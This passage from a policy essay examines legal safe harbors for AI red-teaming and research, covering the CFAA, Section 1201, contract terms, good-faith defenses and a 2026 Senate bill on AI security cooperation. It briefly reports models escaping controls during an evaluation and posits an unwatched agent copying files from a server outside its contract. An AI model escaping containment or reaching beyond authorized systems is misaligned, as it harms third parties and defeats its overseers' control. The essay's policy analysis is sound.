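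The rule is harder to apply to the stray agent. Suppose the agent enters the supplier's server at 2 a.m. and copies 400 files before an employee notices and stops it at 7 a.m. The firm tells the supplier by noon, and the supplier spends $30,000 on investigators. The firm has met the deadline and must pay the bill. A security firm could insure against that expense, but a student probably could not afford it. It is unclear whether the 400 files count against the firm, because the limit on collecting data makes no allowance for accidents. A court would also have to decide whether leaving the agent alone for five hours was a reasonable precaution.

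McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, partly clarify what counts as reasonable. They blame the year's breaches on large companies that skipped basic precautions while testing frontier AI on systems connected to the internet. The victims included Hugging Face and Australia's healthcare website. Most of the incidents went unnoticed until long afterward, which McKinney and Python attribute to poor monitoring. By that standard, the firm whose agent ran unwatched for five hours probably did not take reasonable precautions.

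Different testers need different precautions. A developer can often run an evaluation on an isolated network with copies of the target systems, but a firm testing a hospital's live systems has to let its agent reach them. A better precaution for that firm would be to block the agent from every address outside the contract and have someone on duty who can stop it.

OpenAI, the developer, takes a somewhat different view. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that its models ran with reduced safeguards during the July evaluation and escaped despite existing controls. The company wants governments to require developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. Such a duty could make intrusions rarer, but it would also fall on potential victims. The supplier's weak password should not excuse the firm that failed to contain its agent,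 although it might reduce what the firm has to pay.

### Attackers who claim good faith

Prosecutors and companies can fairly object that thieves will claim to be researchers. Lawmakers can partly answer this objection by requiring whoever claims the defense to prove it. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill about cooperation between AI companies, similarly requires a company that relies on its antitrust exemption to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing certain AI risks. Other purposes may account for only an "insubstantial part" of the action.

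Motive is easier to judge when the defense also depends on conduct. Suppose a thief copies 50,000 customer records on Monday, learns on Tuesday that the company has noticed, and reports the flaw on Wednesday. The report meets the 72-hour deadline, but the thief took far more data than necessary to show the flaw, and the company can prove it from its server logs. Someone who took one record, reported the flaw promptly and kept no copy would qualify for the defense whatever their motive, and would have done little harm.

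A more careful thief could take 50 records and send a report only if caught. Lawmakers could give no weight to a report sent after the sender learns of an investigation, unless the log shows that they were already preparing it. A 24-hour reporting deadline like Belgium's would also leave less time to wait to see whether anyone notices. Testers could protect themselves by leaving a sealed, dated plan with a university or a lawyer before they start. Unlike the registration scheme that Longpre and colleagues suggested, this would not tell the company in advance what they meant to test.

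A rival company could also claim to be studying bias while it collects answers to train its own model. The questions are evidence of its purpose, because a bias study usually repeats the same question with one detail changed, whereas a company copying a model wants answers on as many subjects as possible. The aim of the queries also matters in the Senate bill, whose definition of unauthorized access to an AI system includes systematic querying "designed to distill, replicate, or reconstruct model capabilities". A court could apply that distinction, but a company watching the traffic as it arrives may not be able to, which is a good reason to let companies close accounts before the question of good faith is settled.

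A heavy burden of proof also hurts honest testers, who may have to hire a lawyer to show that they did nothing wrong. The presumption in the illustrative rule helps those who follow the safe practices. In criminal cases, where testers could face prison, lawmakers could also require prosecutors to disprove good faith beyond reasonable doubt once the defendant produced some evidence of it, such as a timely report. Testers could still have to prove good faith in civil suits, where only money is at stake.

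Some attackers would probably still get away with a false claim. But most people who steal data want to keep it, sell it or demand a ransom for it, and the conditions rule out all of these.

### Who could act

Only Congress could adopt a rule as broad as the illustrative one, because such a rule would change federal criminal law, copyright law and contract enforcement. Others could make parts of the change.

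| Who | What they could do | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Create one defense under the CFAA, Section 1201 and companies' terms | Protect tests of computers abroad from foreign law |
| Justice Department | Extend the charging policy to research on bias and harmful output | Stop state charges or private lawsuits, or bind a later administration |
| Copyright Office and Librarian of Congress | Exempt AI research from Section 1201 for three years at a time | Change the CFAA or release anyone from a contract |
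| States | Add a defense to their own computer-crime laws and refuse to enforce terms that ban research | Change federal law |
| Companies | Waive their terms, authorize tests and keep researchers' accounts open | Give permission for suppliers or customers, or prevent a prosecution |

For years, researchers' advocates have asked Congress to act. In 2018, Etcovitch and Van der Merwe's *Coming in from the Cold* proposed a safe harbor covering both the CFAA and Section 1201. New America, a think tank, wants a permanent copyright exemption for security research that supporters would not have to renew every three years. After one of these three-yearly reviews, NTIA acknowledged their limits by endorsing the Librarian's view that some issues "may require a broader solution". The proposed safe harbor and permanent exemption both concern security, however, and Congress would have to go further to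 protect research on bias.

Congress could also limit contract terms, which worry researchers more than either statute does. A 2016 law set a precedent by voiding standard contract terms that forbid customers to post honest reviews. A similar law could void terms that forbid good-faith testing and leave intact those that forbid disrupting the service or copying the model. Companies could still close accounts, though they would object that their terms are the quickest way to stop abuse.

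The Justice Department could act fastest because it can change its own charging policy without a vote. Its computer crime section told the Copyright Office in 2024 that the security exemption "may not be sufficiently broad" for research outside security. The section recommended considering how to cover "bias and other harmful and unlawful outputs", as the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers reported. Extending the charging policy to this research would help few researchers directly, but it would remove an inconsistency that the department has in effect acknowledged.

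Companies could do the most about the problems researchers report most often, which are contracts and closed accounts. If companies shared a standard safe harbor statement, researchers would not have to study new terms for each product. HackerOne compares such statements to Creative Commons, the ready-made licenses that let authors share their work on known conditions. Only a law could protect researchers from companies that decline to adopt a standard statement.

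### Protecting people who share findings

A rule that protects testing but not reporting can leave a flaw unrepaired. A researcher who finds a jailbreak in one company's chatbot may suspect that it also works on those of four other companies. The first company may have promised not to sue, but if the other four have not, warning them carries a legal risk.

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, addresses a similar problem in its bug bounty rules. If a report affects another company, GitHub shares the technical details only after it has told the researcher and the company has promised not to take legal action. It reveals the researcher's identity only with written permission. AI developers could easily adopt the same rules, but a company that refused to make the promise would not get the warning, and its customers would remain at risk.

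Companies also hesitate to share findings with one another. Since 2015, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act has given organizations broad protection from liability when they exchange information for cybersecurity purposes. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law pointed out in 2024 that no equivalent protection exists for sharing the findings of AI red teams.

Antitrust law adds to the hesitation because it subjects agreements between competitors to close scrutiny. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 article in Just Security, reports that companies' lawyers are reluctant to let technical staff contact counterparts at rival companies about security problems. Lawfare argued in March that the perception of a risk can by itself stop cooperation. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, most of the harm comes from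 projects that never take place. It cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns may limit joint work on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in their 2025 joint evaluation.

These accounts resemble what researchers say about the CFAA and have the same weakness, because nobody can count projects that never began. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their findings from rivals, as Just Security acknowledges. Some sharing does take place through the Frontier Model Forum, whose six member companies already have a way to exchange information about threats, according to the Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*.

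The Senate bill would exempt such exchanges from antitrust law. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced it on July 23, 2026, with a matching bill in the House, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. The Just Security article supports the bill, and its writers developed an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors. The article argues that guidance from federal agencies would not be enough, because it would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. The charging policy has the same limitation.

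The article's main precedent comes from cybersecurity. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. Some companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 20 months later. According to the article, the act may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made companies far more certain. If that is right, a statute can be useful even when it mostly confirms existing law. However, the article gives no figures on how much sharing increased.

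The bill would protect only some of the findings from the five tests. Companies could share a jailbreak that substantially helps someone build a biological weapon, because that is one of the listed risks. A chatbot that leaks phone numbers would qualify only if the flaw also created a listed danger or gave a hostile government access. Evidence that a model gives women worse medical advice would not qualify. The bill also gives researchers no defense to a claim under the CFAA, copyright law or a contract.

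The exemption for sharing information could even make researchers' work harder. Just Security mentions account details and patterns of behavior among the information that companies could share to catch people copying their models. A researcher sending thousands of automated questions might look like one of those people, and a ban at one company could then spread to others. The exemption does not permit boycotts, but a researcher might never find out why several companies had closed their accounts.

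A separate exemption covers agreements to limit the "testing, or evaluation" of AI to reduce the listed risks. Developers would have to notify the Justice Department first, but the department would keep the notice secret. The sponsors presumably had the companies' own tests in mind. Read literally, the wording could also cover an agreement to keep outsiders from testing whether AI gives dangerous biological advice. Congress could prevent this by stating that neither exemption covers agreements to exclude good-faith researchers.
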